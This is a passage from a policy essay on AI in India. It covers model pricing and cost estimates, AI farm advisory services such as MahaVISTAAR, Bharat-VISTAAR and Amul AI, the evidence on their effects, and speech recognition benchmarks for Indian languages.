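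The market seems to be splitting by task. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain share in repetitive automation. Mozilla finds that both open and closed models can do tasks that would take less than eight hours, while closed models lead on longer ones. The sort of work Nilekani cares about, such as answering a question about when to sow onions, is very short, so commoditisation has gone furthest there. It has gone much less far in software engineering, where the laboratories earn a lot of their money.

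### Laboratories as rivals to their customers

Application makers face competition from their own suppliers. Anthropic sells Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software, and also sells access to the models that other companies use to build similar tools. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, treats continued demand for Claude Code and the company's other products as essential to paying for its computing contracts. A laboratory can run its own model at cost, while an independent rival must pay the list price or negotiate a discount. If an application is profitable, its model supplier has the means and a reason to copy it.

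Cloud companies stand between models and applications. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). Anthropic has not disclosed how much it pays each of them, so outsiders cannot tell how Anthropic and the three companies divide the profit.

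*Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of the Indian finance ministry's Economic Survey for 2025–26, accepts that the market is concentrated, with a few large firms controlling the development of advanced models and influencing their pricing. It still recommends applications for particular sectors, on the ground that trying to build the most advanced models would cost India too much. This is Nilekani's strategy without his premise that models will become a commodity. It is easier to defend, because a country that cannot afford to compete in models has good reason to work elsewhere even if that premise is wrong.

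### What happened when mobile data became cheap

One layer of technology, mobile data, has already become very cheap in India. Reliance Jio entered the mobile market in September 2016 with months of free data, and its rivals had to follow. A gigabyte cost about 270 rupees in 2014 and about 10 rupees a decade later.

Users gained the most. Value also moved to applications, which is largely consistent with Nilekani's premise, but American companies owned many of the largest ones, such as Google's YouTube and Meta's WhatsApp. The network operators did badly. Aircel and Reliance Communications went into insolvency, and Vodafone and Idea merged into a company that the government later had to rescue. The two strong survivors, Jio and Airtel, raised their prices in 2024. Data had been cheap partly because of a price war, which ended once enough operators had left the market.

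AI prices could follow the same course if laboratories are selling below cost. Anthropic's adjusted margin suggests that it is not doing so now, although that figure leaves out some real expenses. A crash in AI investment could also push prices the other way for a while and leave cheap data centres behind. In *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty*, Srinivasan (2026) lists both a price change and a bursting bubble among the shocks that Indian services should be able to survive.

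The spread of India's telephone networks supports public investment rather than waiting for others to compete. According to Policy Circle's *Public AI infrastructure can give India its next UPI moment*, public investment in a core capability came first, and competition among domestic manufacturers then lowered prices and helped the networks spread.

### One question a week from 100 million farmers

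A rough calculation shows what the kind of service Nilekani wants would cost at current prices. If 100 million farmers each made one three-minute voice query a week, they would make 5.2 billion a year. Other software would turn speech into text and back, so the language model would handle only text. The calculation assumes that for each query the model reads 4,000 tokens, which include the question, the model's instructions, and notes on local weather and crops. It also assumes that the model writes 1,000 tokens, roughly two minutes of speech in an Indian language.

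On Opus 5.5, reading would cost 1.6 cents and writing 2 cents. The table compares this with the two open-weight models, using the prices from Willison and Brain Drip and an assumed exchange rate of 90 rupees to the dollar. M2.5 counts as small because it uses only 10 billion of its 230 billion parameters at a time. Kimi has about 3 trillion parameters in total.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost per query | Cost per year |
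|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, closed | $4 / $20 | 3.2 rupees | $187 million |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, large open-weight | $2 / $10 | 1.6 rupees | $94 million |
| MiniMax M2.5, small open-weight | $0.30 / $1.10 | 0.2 rupees | $12 million |

Only the small model meets Nilekani's target of one rupee per transaction. In February 2026 he said that the cost of inference had to drop dramatically before AI could work for the masses, according to New Kerala's *Nilekani*. Yet the government could already afford even the most expensive option in the table, which comes to about 170 rupees per farmer per year. It pays most farming families 6,000 rupees a year in income support, and the total bill of about 17 billion rupees would be smaller than its subsidy for UPI.

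The estimate depends heavily on how much the model writes. Many models reason in text that the user never sees, and suppliers charge for it as output. With 3,000 extra reasoning tokens, the yearly cost rises to about $500 million on Opus 5.5 and $29 million on M2.5. Speech software and phone calls would raise all of these figures, and bulk discounts would lower them.

Quality could easily matter more than any of this. A small model that is good at English programming may give poor farm advice in Marathi, and a farmer who sprays the wrong chemical loses far more than the three rupees a cheaper model saves.

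Business Today (2026) reports that Nilekani has asked for AI that Indians can afford in rupees rather than dollars. When a foreign laboratory bills in dollars, its services become more expensive for Indians whenever the rupee falls. Running an open-weight model in an Indian data centre avoids some of that currency risk, though the operator still has to import the chips.

### Who keeps the benefit

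Suppose a good answer is worth 50 rupees to a farmer, and a state government pays the 3 rupees it costs to run the model. That money goes to the laboratory, which passes much of it on to cloud companies and chip makers. The Indian company that operates the helpline earns whatever fee the state agrees to, and if ten other companies could run the same service, that fee will be low. Economists would count this as a very good use of public money, but it would add little to the profits of India's technology companies.

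If the price of the model then fell from 3 rupees to 20 paise, the state would save most of its bill, but the operator would be no better placed against its ten rivals, which could buy the same model at the same price. To keep a margin, an application maker needs something its competitors cannot buy. Amul has a relationship with its member farmers that a foreign laboratory could not easily copy. A start-up that adds a Hindi interface to somebody else's model has much less protection.

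This is why the benefit to India could be large while the profit to Indian companies stays small. The Economic Survey calls for the value created from India's data to remain in the country, and Civilsdaily's *The next DPI* describes India as a net importer of finished intelligence despite the data and engineers it supplies. Cheap applications could make farmers, patients and pupils better off without correcting that imbalance, since India would still import the models. Any gain from a publicly funded farm service, for example, will appear in harvests and household incomes long before it appears in a company's accounts.

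## AI advice for farmers

At the February summit, Nilekani said that planning for AI should start from its users, and asked how to "take a half a billion farmers and improve their earnings", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026). Farm advice is the application he cites most. His usual examples are MahaVISTAAR, which serves farmers in Maharashtra, and the services in Ethiopia and at Amul that reused its methods. The central government also runs a national version, Bharat-VISTAAR.

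Indian farmers have few experts to ask. India has fewer than one extension worker (a public adviser to farmers) for every 750 farmers, according to *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes five AI services that the Gates Foundation funded in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Amul's 3.6 million dairy farmers share about 1,400 vets, according to EkStep Foundation's *100 AI Diffusion Pathways by 2030* (2026).

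### Three services on one design

Maharashtra's state government launched the MahaVISTAAR app on 21 May 2025, according to Pawar's *AI Farmer* (2026). Elets eGov reported that the state's agriculture department built it with EkStep, the non-profit that Nilekani backs, and other partners, including the Centre for Open Societal Systems. Farmers can type or speak to it in Marathi or English. In February 2026 the state added a language model for Bhili, a tribal language, and a telephone service for people without smartphones, according to FinTech BizNews' *30 Lakh Farmers Accessed Maha-Vistaar AI App*.

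The central government launched Bharat-VISTAAR on 17 February 2026 with a budget of 1.5 billion rupees, according to Tech Observer's *Centre Launches AI-Powered Bharat-VISTAAR Platform for Farmers*. Farmers can use an app or a website, or call 155261 from any phone to talk to a voice assistant named Bharati (ChiniMandi's *‘Bharat-VISTAAR’ launched*). The platform started in Hindi and English, with information on ten central government schemes. Officials promised Tamil, Bengali, Assamese and Kannada within three months, Firstpost reported.

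Each state has to connect its own schemes and offices, which takes time. Telangana signed up only on 12 November, according to the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy's *ఏఐ ఆధారిత వ్యవసాయ సేవలకు ‘భారత్‌ విస్తార్‌’* (2026). The state planned a Telugu app within three weeks and a WhatsApp service within two months, but allowed six months to a year to add its own schemes and circulars.

The dairy service, Amul AI, advises on animal husbandry and dairy practice through its assistant, Sarlaben. India's IT ministry and EkStep backed the service, according to AI News (2026).

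All three services use OpenAgriNet, a shared design with open-source software that any state or cooperative can adapt. In the slide presentation *OpenAgriNet*, Jagadish Babu, EkStep's chief operating officer, gives the example of a farmer who asks whether her standing wheat is at risk of disease this week. If she asks aloud, speech software first turns the question into text. A program called an orchestrator then identifies the information needed and requests it from the institutions that hold it. The weather office supplies data showing 82% humidity, temperatures of 18–24°C and four days of fog. A satellite monitoring service supplies the wheat's growth stage, and the Indian Council of Agricultural Research supplies the conditions that trigger yellow rust, a fungal disease. The language model uses this information to reply that the risk is high and that she should inspect the crop on the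 second or third day and spray fungicide if she finds lesions.

Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, because the model answers from documents and data that the system has just fetched. Babu's design principle is that the model should do "minimal reasoning" and leave authority with the institutions. OpenAgriNet says MahaVISTAAR draws on crop manuals from agricultural universities, official weather data, wholesale market prices and a register of warehouses. It also shows farmers where each answer came from, according to the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026).

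OpenAgriNet's introduction to the MahaVISTAAR code does not name the language model it uses. In February, Anthropic said it was "working towards deployments of Claude" through OpenAgriNet, according to Capacity.

The wheat example also shows how general the advice still is. Its weather and crop data describe a whole district, so two farmers there would get the same warning even if one had planted a rust-resistant variety. More specific advice requires a record of who farms which plot. The government had issued more than 76 million Farmer IDs for this purpose, according to its Press Information Bureau, but about 40% of the country's sown area was still not linked to one in August 2026 (Business Standard's *About 40% of India's sown area yet to be linked* (2026)).

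MahaVISTAAR's builders first made existing knowledge easier to reach and left personal advice for later, as Babu explained at a panel described in *From Pilots to Proof* (Sirsikar, Mohan and Pradhan, 2026). This order was sensible, but it means that MahaVISTAAR began as a much better way to look up public information, which is useful but less than the personal farm adviser that some of the publicity suggests.

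### Thirty-four days at Amul

Nilekani's favourite example of speed is the Amul launch. By his account, he met Prime Minister Narendra Modi on 8 January 2026 to discuss AI for farmers, and Modi suggested including cattle, which cannot tell anyone when they are sick. The prime minister's office met officials and Amul the same day, and the service opened on 11 February, according to The Free Press Journal's *'India Can Lead World In AI Diffusion For Public Good'* (2026). Amul Dairy (2026) confirms the launch date, but the January date comes only from Nilekani. He calls the interval three weeks, although it was 34 days. He may be counting from when the engineers started.

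The systems and records Amul had before January matter more than the two missing weeks. Amul already ran an automatic milk-collection system and an app called Pashudhan (Co-op News' *World’s largest dairy co-op Amul launches AI farm assistant*). Its records covered about two billion milk purchases a year and veterinary treatment for nearly 30 million cattle, according to Dairy News 7x7. OpenAgriNet's software had also been deployed twice before. In five weeks, the team added a conversational assistant to records that had been kept for decades.

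That is still fast, and it supports Nilekani's view that an institution with good data can add AI quickly. It is much weaker evidence about places with poor records.

"100 by 2030" is an attempt to repeat the experience elsewhere. Its twelve founders, including EkStep, Anthropic, the Google and Gates foundations, the UN Development Programme and the governments of Ethiopia, Italy and Kenya, want to produce 100 "diffusion pathways" by the end of the decade. Each pathway has a playbook that explains how someone brought an AI service to large numbers of people, and a toolkit of code, tests and training material that the next organisation can reuse. EkStep says technology was only about 30% of what AI projects needed to reach that scale. The rest included preparing data, training staff and getting institutions to agree.

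EkStep's evidence is the shrinking launch times that Nilekani gave at the Raisina dinner. Shared knowledge probably did save time. But the projects in Maharashtra, Ethiopia and Gujarat had different users, subjects and starting data, so nobody can tell how much of the time saved came from the playbook and how much from Amul's cattle records.

A more serious weakness is that the founders could reach their target of 100 pathways without measuring harvests or showing that anyone's income, health or schooling improved. A pathway counts once another organisation could use it as a starting point. Its toolkit must include tests for harm and criteria for pausing a service, which is a good rule.

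### How many farmers use them

Published figures for MahaVISTAAR are inconsistent. Digital Watch's *Building Population-Scale Digital Public Infrastructure for AI*, a report of a February 2026 session with Nilekani, gives 2.5 million downloads. FinTech BizNews reported that month that three million farmers had accessed the app, and in March EkStep wrote that over three million of the state's 16 million farmers "now use it". In June, however, Pawar reported in The Hitavada that the app was passing one million downloads. In August the World Bank, which supports the project, gave a figure of more than three million.

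The numbers may differ because the lower one comes from Google's app store, which shows only thresholds such as one million and five million, while the higher ones include people who reach the service in other ways. Three million would be nearly a fifth of Maharashtra's farmers, and one million would be about 6%.

The World Bank calls the downloads proof that farmers are eager for advice. The downloads show at least curiosity, but a farmer who installed the app because an official asked and never opened it again counts as much as one who consults it every week. None of these figures measures how many people returned for more advice.

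The large figures for the other two services count potential users. The figure in the title of NITI Aayog's *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* exceeds the number of farmers any Indian chatbot is known to have served. Amul expects to reach 3.6 million milk producers, according to DeshGujarat's *Amul launches AI assistant ‘Sarlaben’ to support Gujarat dairy farmers* (2026), which is a million more than the figure Nilekani gave at the Raisina dinner.

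Query counts are more informative, and the government has published some for an older chatbot, Kisan e-Mitra. It had answered more than 9.3 million questions by December 2025 and was handling over 8,000 a day in 11 languages, according to the Press Information Bureau. The earlier cost estimate assumed one question a week from 100 million farmers, or about 14 million a day. At Kisan e-Mitra's volume, even the most expensive model in that estimate would cost only about 26,000 rupees a day, so the difficulty for now is getting farmers to use the chatbot.

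People who do use the services seem to like the answers. The research firm 60 Decibels surveyed more than 800 users in Kenya and Bihar, and Collis and colleagues report an average net promoter score of 60, compared with the firm's benchmark of 40 for digital farm services in Bihar. The score is the share of people who would warmly recommend a service minus the share who would not. But satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy, and 30% of respondents had a university degree or similar qualification, a far higher share than among small farmers generally. A third of all respondents did not find the information easy to understand, and less educated farmers were more likely to struggle.

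### The monsoon forecasts of 2025

Before the 2025 summer planting season, the Indian government texted 38.8 million farmers in 13 states a forecast of when the monsoon would reach their area. These one-way messages had the widest documented reach of any AI farm project in India. Most of the crop depends on the monsoon's arrival date, because seedlings can die in a dry spell if a farmer sows too early, and sowing late shortens the growing season.

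The forecasts came from AI weather models, which learn from decades of past weather. A Google executive quoted in Digital Watch's *AI for Social Good Using Technology to Create Real-World Impact* said that one was the company's NeuralGCM. IANS's *India’s progress in AI holds lessons for wider developing economies* (2026) quotes Michael Kremer, the World Bank's chief economist, as saying that Indian agencies tested and combined several models, and the result predicted the year's unusual monsoon. Ethiopia is now following India's example. Kremer concluded that governments have an important role where a service would do a lot of good but earn little. This fits Samdub's evidence that start-ups are not building for poor farmers.

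According to the Press Information Bureau, 31–52% of the farmers questioned in follow-up surveys had adjusted their sowing or land preparation because of the forecasts. If that held for everyone who got a message, more than ten million farmers changed their plans. But the published result has no comparison group. Farmers also watch the sky and their neighbours, so some who said they followed the forecast might have waited anyway. A changed sowing date also doesn't show that the harvest improved.

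A randomised trial in Telangana fills part of this gap. Fiona Burlig, Amir Jina and colleagues gave farmers in some of 250 villages a forecast, weeks in advance, of when the monsoon would arrive, and compared them with farmers in the villages that got none. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected cut the land they planted by about a fifth, while those who got good news spent more on inputs such as seed and fertiliser. The farmers with bad news harvested less but ended up with more savings, partly because they had not invested in a poor season.

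The trial is good evidence that an accurate forecast changes what farmers do and can leave them better off. It also shows that yield can be the wrong measure, because the best response to an unfavorable forecast may be to plant less. The forecast came from a German climate institute, not from the AI models of 2025, so the trial supports the idea behind the text messages but doesn't measure their effect.

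### Why a chatbot needs different evidence

A monsoon forecast is a single prediction that researchers can check against the weather within weeks. Before sending forecasts to farmers, they can also run the model on past years and count how often it would have been right. Everyone in an area gets the same message, so a trial that compares villages with and without it measures the effect of that one message.

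A conversational adviser makes thousands of different claims, and nobody records whether most of them were right. Its answer can change with the farmer's accent or wording, or when the operator updates the model. Evaluators therefore have to check a large sample of real conversations, starting from the audio, and have agronomists judge whether each answer was correct and safe. Collis and colleagues have published reference questions and answers for testing language models on small-scale farming, which help with part of this checking. EkStep says MahaVISTAAR's builders looked for failures such as wrong dosages before launch, but it does not say how often they found them.

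Even an accurate chatbot might not raise incomes. Farmers choose whether to use one, and those who do are probably keener or better educated than their neighbours, so comparing users with non-users would overstate the chatbot's benefit. Surveys of existing users, such as 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), with 450 farmers in Kenya, cannot remove this bias. A randomised trial would avoid it if it assigned whole villages rather than individual farmers, because farmers pass advice on to one another.

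The nearest Indian evidence comes from an older kind of digital advice service. Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) studied 13,675 rice farmers in five districts of Odisha, where the service was expanding, and randomly chose who got it first. Farmers with access knew more about recommended practices and used more of them. Their rice yields rose modestly, and they were much less likely to lose a crop. The benefit seems to have been concentrated in areas hit by certain kinds of bad weather. Two of the researchers work for Precision Development, the non-profit behind the service, but the study also used satellite data, which do not depend on farmers' reports.

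The Odisha result makes it plausible that advice by phone can help at scale. It does not transfer directly to a chatbot, because the Odisha service relied mainly on recorded messages that people had written and checked in advance. It therefore did not carry the main risk of a language model, which is that it composes a wrong answer on the spot.

Trials of chatbots themselves are under way, mostly in Africa. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* covers 600 Kenyan villages and tests Farmer.Chat, an assistant from the non-profit Digital Green that also has users in India. It will measure farmers' knowledge, productivity and income, and is due to end in March 2027. Researchers registered an Ethiopian trial, *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026), in June. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*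 covers 240 villages in Nigeria. Every farmer in that trial can use the AI tool, so it can test how a chatbot should present risk but not whether farmers are better off with a chatbot.

Indian ministers have made claims without waiting for such results. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, said in October that sugarcane yields in Baramati, in Maharashtra, had risen by 40% with 30% less water and fertiliser "simply through voice on a phone", IANS reported. He gave no comparison group. The Baramati project also uses satellite images, weather stations and soil sensors, so even if the figures are right, a voice assistant cannot account for all of the gains.

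At the panel that Sirsikar and colleagues describe, Mamata Pradhan of the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) complained that organisations expand digital farm projects before evaluating them rigorously. So far, this is true of both MahaVISTAAR and Bharat-VISTAAR.

### Wrong advice and missing farmers

A wrong pesticide dose can destroy a whole crop, IFPRI warns in an account of Farm Vaidya, a start-up it advised. Retrieval makes such mistakes less likely because the model works from an approved manual, but it cannot prevent all of them. For example, speech software may mishear the name of the pest, so that the system retrieves correct guidance for a different problem.

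Scale also makes errors worse because a mistake in a shared database reaches every farmer who asks, while an extension worker who misremembers a dose misleads only a few villages. If one answer in a thousand were harmful, a service answering 14 million questions a day would give 14,000 harmful answers.

Some farmers will get no advice. More than half of Farmer.Chat's questions came from men, possibly because many women farmers have no smartphone, according to ISDM's *Ask, and they receive*. Phone lines reduce this problem but depend more on speech recognition. Land records can also exclude farmers. Soumya Swaminathan, an Indian scientist, pointed out that women often farm land they do not formally own and may be missing from the data, according to Digital Watch's *AI Meets Agriculture*. Tenants could be missing too. A general warning about wheat rust can still reach these farmers because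 it needs no personal data. But the more a service relies on Farmer IDs, the more it could repeat what happened in Jharkhand, where households without a linked Aadhaar number lost food.

Others understand the advice but cannot follow it. In the survey of Kenya and Bihar, half of those who had not acted on the advice said this was because they lacked money or supplies such as seed and fertiliser. This supports Samdub's argument that farming needs structural reform, although it hardly shows that advice distracts from that reform. A chatbot that also helped farmers apply for credit or subsidies would solve some of the problem, and Maharashtra plans for MahaVISTAAR to help with forms for government payments.

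EkStep responds to the worry about errors by saying that AI should improve a farmer's judgement, not replace the vet. It adds that waiting also does harm, because people make bad decisions today for lack of knowledge that already exists. This is a strong point in a country with so few advisers. Many Indian farmers now get their advice from the shop that sells them pesticide, which has a financial interest in recommending a spray, so a chatbot could make some mistakes and still give better advice.

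India could find out fairly cheaply whether Bharat-VISTAAR improves harvests. The service is still adding states and languages, and officials cannot introduce it everywhere at once. Anyone can call the helpline, but Telangana's extension workers could demonstrate it first in villages chosen at random. Researchers could then compare the next harvest in those villages with the harvest in villages still waiting for a visit, much as Cole and colleagues did in Odisha.

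## Speech and text in Indian languages

The farm helplines work only if software understands what callers say. Nilekani regards voice as the only practical interface that could bring digital equality to India, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). Much of his case for India in particular also depends on its languages, because Indian builders would have an advantage if their software understood Marathi or Telugu better than American software does. Cheap models alone do not give them that advantage.

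### Why Indian speech is hard for software

India has more than 700 living languages, 22 of which the constitution recognises as "scheduled" languages, according to a team at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru. Speech software learns mainly from transcribed recordings, and most Indian languages have few. For *SraVaani 1.0*, Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues (2026) trained a system on about 30,600 hours of transcribed speech pooled from 24 public collections. Hindi had 3,615 of those hours, while 24 languages had less than one hour each.

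Indians also switch languages in the middle of a sentence. AI4Bharat, a research lab at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, calls this the main way they communicate and says models trained on "pure" text often fail at it. Speech is also harder to recognize over phone lines, which cut off the high frequencies that help to tell an "s" from an "f".

Written Indian languages also have a cost problem, because a model whose token vocabulary comes mostly from English breaks a Hindi word into many small pieces. The same answer therefore costs more and takes longer to generate in Hindi. The problem has shrunk. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that a short greeting in Hindi took 90 tokens on its older models and 31 on the new GPT-4o, compared with 24 in English.

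### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

Most voice assistants are a chain of separate programs:

1. A speech recogniser turns the caller's audio into text.
2. If the language model works best in English, a translation program converts the question. Some recognisers combine these two steps. Saaras, from the Indian company Sarvam AI, can return a Hindi sentence in Hindi script, in Roman letters or directly in English, according to Sarvam AI's *Saaras*.
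3. The language model writes an answer, often using documents that the system has just retrieved.
4. A translation program puts the answer back into the caller's language, if necessary.
5. A speech synthesiser reads the answer aloud.

An assistant can only hold a spoken conversation in a language that every step supports, from recognising speech to producing it. Saaras recognises 22 Indian languages, but the Press Information Bureau lists voices in only 11 for Sarvam's conversation product. Such a service might understand a question in Maithili but be unable to answer aloud in that language.

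### Word error rate

Researchers usually measure the recogniser by its word error rate. They compare its transcript with one that people have checked, and count the words it replaced (S, for substitutions), left out (D, for deletions) and added (I, for insertions). If the correct transcript has N words, the rate is

(S + D + I) / N × 100.

The Hindi sentence *vah doctor ke paas nahin gaya* ("he did not go to the doctor") has six words. If a recogniser leaves out only *nahin* ("not"), it makes one deletion, and the word error rate is 1/6, or 17%. If it gets every word right but writes "doctor" in Hindi script where the reference has Roman letters, a strict count treats that as a substitution, and the rate is again 17%. The change of script is harmless, but omitting *nahin* reverses the meaning. The rate can also exceed 100%, because a recogniser can add any number of words that nobody said.

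The media company Josh Talks and AI4Bharat deal with the spelling problem by accepting every valid way of writing each word. Josh Talks' *Building Voice of India* (2026) describes their benchmark of 536 hours of unscripted phone conversation in 15 languages. Most of the recordings are private, so developers cannot tune their systems to them. OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe got 18.6% of words wrong on a public test of people reading Tamil aloud and 64.2% wrong on the benchmark's Tamil phone calls, even though the benchmark's scoring is more generous.

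This method still counts a lost "not" as one error among many, so Josh Talks' *How Well Does Microsoft Speech-to-Text Understand Indian Speech?* (2026) reports negations separately. Microsoft's recogniser dropped 6% of them, against 1% for Sarvam Audio. In one Hindi clip, a speaker said people could not give something even a little attention, but Microsoft's transcript had the speaker saying they could. That kind of mistake could mislead a farmer asking about a spray she must not use.

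### How errors and delay add up

Each program in the chain works on the output of the one before. If the recogniser preserves the meaning of 90% of questions and the language model answers 95% of those correctly, callers get a good answer about 86% of the time. Adding two translations that each preserve the meaning 95% of the time would lower this to 77%. These figures are invented, but they show why a service would avoid translation if its language model is good enough in Telugu.

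If the recogniser writes a word that sounds like the right one, the language model can often work out what the caller meant from the rest of the sentence. It has much less evidence when the recogniser puts in an ordinary word that sounds nothing like what the caller said. Josh Talks' *How well does ElevenLabs Scribe v2 understand Indian Speech?* (2026) finds that 9.9% of the wrong words from ElevenLabs, an American company, were of this second kind, compared with 6.3% for Saaras v3. Two recognisers with the same error rate can therefore differ in how much trouble their mistakes cause later in the system.

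Delays add up in the same way. The assistant has to wait perhaps half a second to be sure the caller has finished. Sarvam AI says its recogniser typically takes under a quarter of a second. If the language model then took 0.7 seconds to start answering and the synthesiser took 0.3, the caller would hear nothing for about 1.75 seconds, and two translations could push that past two seconds. People in conversation normally leave a gap of about a fifth of a second.

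Developers shorten the wait by overlapping the steps. The recogniser can start transcribing while the caller is still talking, and the synthesiser can speak the first sentence while the language model generates the next. Sarvam AI's *Introducing Saaras V3* gives a time to first text of under 150 milliseconds in the model's fastest mode. The Press Information Bureau says Sarvam's whole conversation product has a delay of under half a second, but doesn't say where the measurement starts and stops.

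Newer models, such as Google's Gemini and Sarvam Audio, take in speech directly, with no separate recogniser. Sarvam built its model on a language model with 3 billion parameters, according to Business Today (2026). Because the same model handles sound and meaning, it can use the context of the conversation to work out an unclear word. *IndicContextEval* (2026) measured the effect in eight Indian languages. Helpful background information in the prompt cut Gemini 3 Flash's error rate from 24.3% to 17.5%, and Sarvam Audio's from 20.4% to 15.7%. A farm service could easily supply such information, since it usually knows the caller's district and the crops that grow there.

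A chain can get part of this benefit. The latest version of Saaras accepts a list of up to 50 names or technical terms to recognise, which could include local pesticides. A chain also leaves a transcript at each step, so when a caller gets bad advice, the operator can see whether the recogniser transcribed the question wrongly or the language model answered it wrongly. A model that goes straight from speech to speech is harder to check unless it also produces a transcript of the question. For a public service, being able to check may matter more than saving a second.

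### Three Indian builders

AI4Bharat gives away its data and models. Business Today reported that Nilekani praised its work on 22 languages and on tribal ones at the Raisina Dialogue. He and his wife Rohini donated 360 million rupees to set up a research centre there in 2022. Its IndicVoices collection of natural speech held more than 7,000 hours when it was released in 2024. In September 2026, AI4Bharat and Bodhan AI, which IIT Madras incubated, released open models for speech recognition, speech synthesis, translation and reading printed text (Vishnukumar V, 2026, *IIT Madras’ Bodhan AI, AI4Bharat launches four open models for Indian languages*). The speech synthesis model covers 23 languages, about twice as many as Sarvam's conversation product.

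Bhashini is the government's language platform, launched in July 2022. It supplies translation, speech recognition and speech synthesis to public services that would otherwise have to build their own. Its translation data include 246 million pairs of matching sentences, according to an answer to the Parliament of India. For some languages, it had to create the data from scratch. In IANS's *Data key to take language AI to every citizen* (2026), its chief executive, Amitabh Nag, said that people went into the field with pictures, described them aloud and translated what they had said.

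News On AIR (2026) reported that by March 2026, more than 500 government websites used Bhashini and it was handling over 15 million requests a day. That is about 2% of the number of daily UPI payments. The number of people using Bhashini must be much smaller than the number of requests, because each request is a single run of a model. One spoken question and answer needs at least two requests, and translating a long web page may need many. According to the Press Information Bureau, Bhashini had also passed 1.2 million downloads. That is modest for a national platform after more than three years.

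Sarvam, which also trains large language models, sells speech software to businesses. It says it trained its Saaras V3 model on over a million hours of audio, roughly 33 times the transcribed speech that the IISc team could assemble from public sources, though some of Sarvam's audio may have no transcript. Sarvam also says customers have used its recogniser on more than 100 million minutes of speech, but it doesn't show how much of that came from farmers or patients and how much from sales calls.

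### Indian and global systems compared

When Saaras V3 came out in February 2026, Sarvam said the model beat Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o Transcribe on Indian languages (Shivam, 2026). The August results from Josh Talks largely support this claim for phone speech. The table gives error rates in per cent, with a dash where Josh Talks did not score a system.

| System | Hindi | Marathi | Telugu | Maithili | Bhojpuri |
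|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indic-Transcribe-core (AI4Bharat and Bodhan AI) | 3.5 | 5.7 | 11.4 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Saaras v3 (Sarvam) | 3.8 | 6.5 | 13.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 4.7 | 8.8 | 18.4 | 20.3 | 15.3 |
| Amazon Transcribe | 4.8 | 7.7 | 13.9 | – | 27.5 |
| Scribe v2 (ElevenLabs) | 5.9 | 10.3 | 19.6 | – | 17.6 |
| Realtime transcription (OpenAI) | 10.3 | 20.5 | 30.0 | – | 31.2 |

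In Hindi, Saaras leads Gemini by less than one word in a hundred, a difference few callers would notice. Its lead is about five words in a hundred in Telugu and eight in Assamese. Gemini does better than Saaras in Bhojpuri, Chhattisgarhi and Urdu, all close relatives of Hindi. Amazon's system almost matches Saaras in Telugu and beats Gemini in Marathi, but it gets more than a quarter of Bhojpuri words wrong. OpenAI's system gets three in ten Telugu words wrong.

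Readers have reason to be careful with this ranking. AI4Bharat helped create both the benchmark and the top-ranked recogniser, and Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar also co-founded AI4Bharat. Scores also depend on the set-up. The page for Bodhan AI's *Indic-Transcribe-core* gives Gemini 3 Pro an error rate of 9.3% for Hindi on the same benchmark, twice the figure Josh Talks reports.

The IISc team, which had support from Google, compared Saaras v3 with Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model than Gemini 3 Pro. Both had an error rate of 14.5% in Hindi, and they were almost level in Telugu, at 28.7% and 28.9%. These rates are higher than those from Josh Talks partly because the IISc researchers accepted only one spelling of each word. In Manipuri, Saaras had an error rate of 37.8% and Gemini 103.4%, so Gemini's transcripts were useless. The Manipuri test used only 20 minutes of audio, but a gap that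 large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The ranking changes again for specialised speech. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (2026) found that Google's speech service had a lower error rate than Sarvam's on farm conversations in Telugu, 33.2% against 46.5%, though Sarvam handled farming terms better than its overall rate suggests. In Odia, Google's error rate was 70.7% and Sarvam's was 35.8%. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025) tested clinical speech in Hindi, where Gemini's error rate was 18.5% and Sarvam's was 39.0%. That test came before Saaras V3, so Sarvam may have improved since. Anyone choosing a recogniser for a helpline would still benefit from testing it on recordings of their own callers.

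National averages also hide who gets poor service. *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) treats an error rate of 20% as a rough limit for practical use. District error rates, averaged across four systems, ranged from about 4% in Nainital, in the Hindi-speaking north, to 44% in Mannarakkat, in Kerala. Migrants fared worst, with rates of 55–65% for Chhattisgarhi speakers in Tamil Nadu. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate rose from 13% on the clearest quarter of the recordings to 23% on the noisiest. Very short clips were also difficult, and Amazon's error rate nearly doubled on those under two seconds. This is a problem for helplines, where callers often answer questions about their crop or village in a word or two.

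### Whether local builders can keep their lead

By August 2026 Google and Amazon had nearly caught up with Sarvam in Hindi, and Amazon had also nearly caught up in Telugu. Local systems still led in Odia, Assamese and Maithili. Those results may already be out of date, because they predate Gemini 4, GPT-6 and Sarvam's replacement of Saaras v3 with v4. Vivek Raghavan, Sarvam's other co-founder, conceded in November that models "have become better in Indian languages", Business Standard reported, though he argued that AI for India has to be native to those languages.

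The local lead seems to come from data rather than any special method. Pulikodan and colleagues also tested 32 languages and dialects that neither Sarvam nor Google claims to support, such as Mizo and Tulu. Gemini 3 Flash had an average error rate of 67.8% on these, slightly better than Saaras v3's 73.6%. SraVaani averaged 50.2%, helped by training on speech from the same collection as the test. Its error rates ranged from 9.5% in Garo to 93.9% in Nyishi. No system is yet good enough for a helpline in most of these languages.

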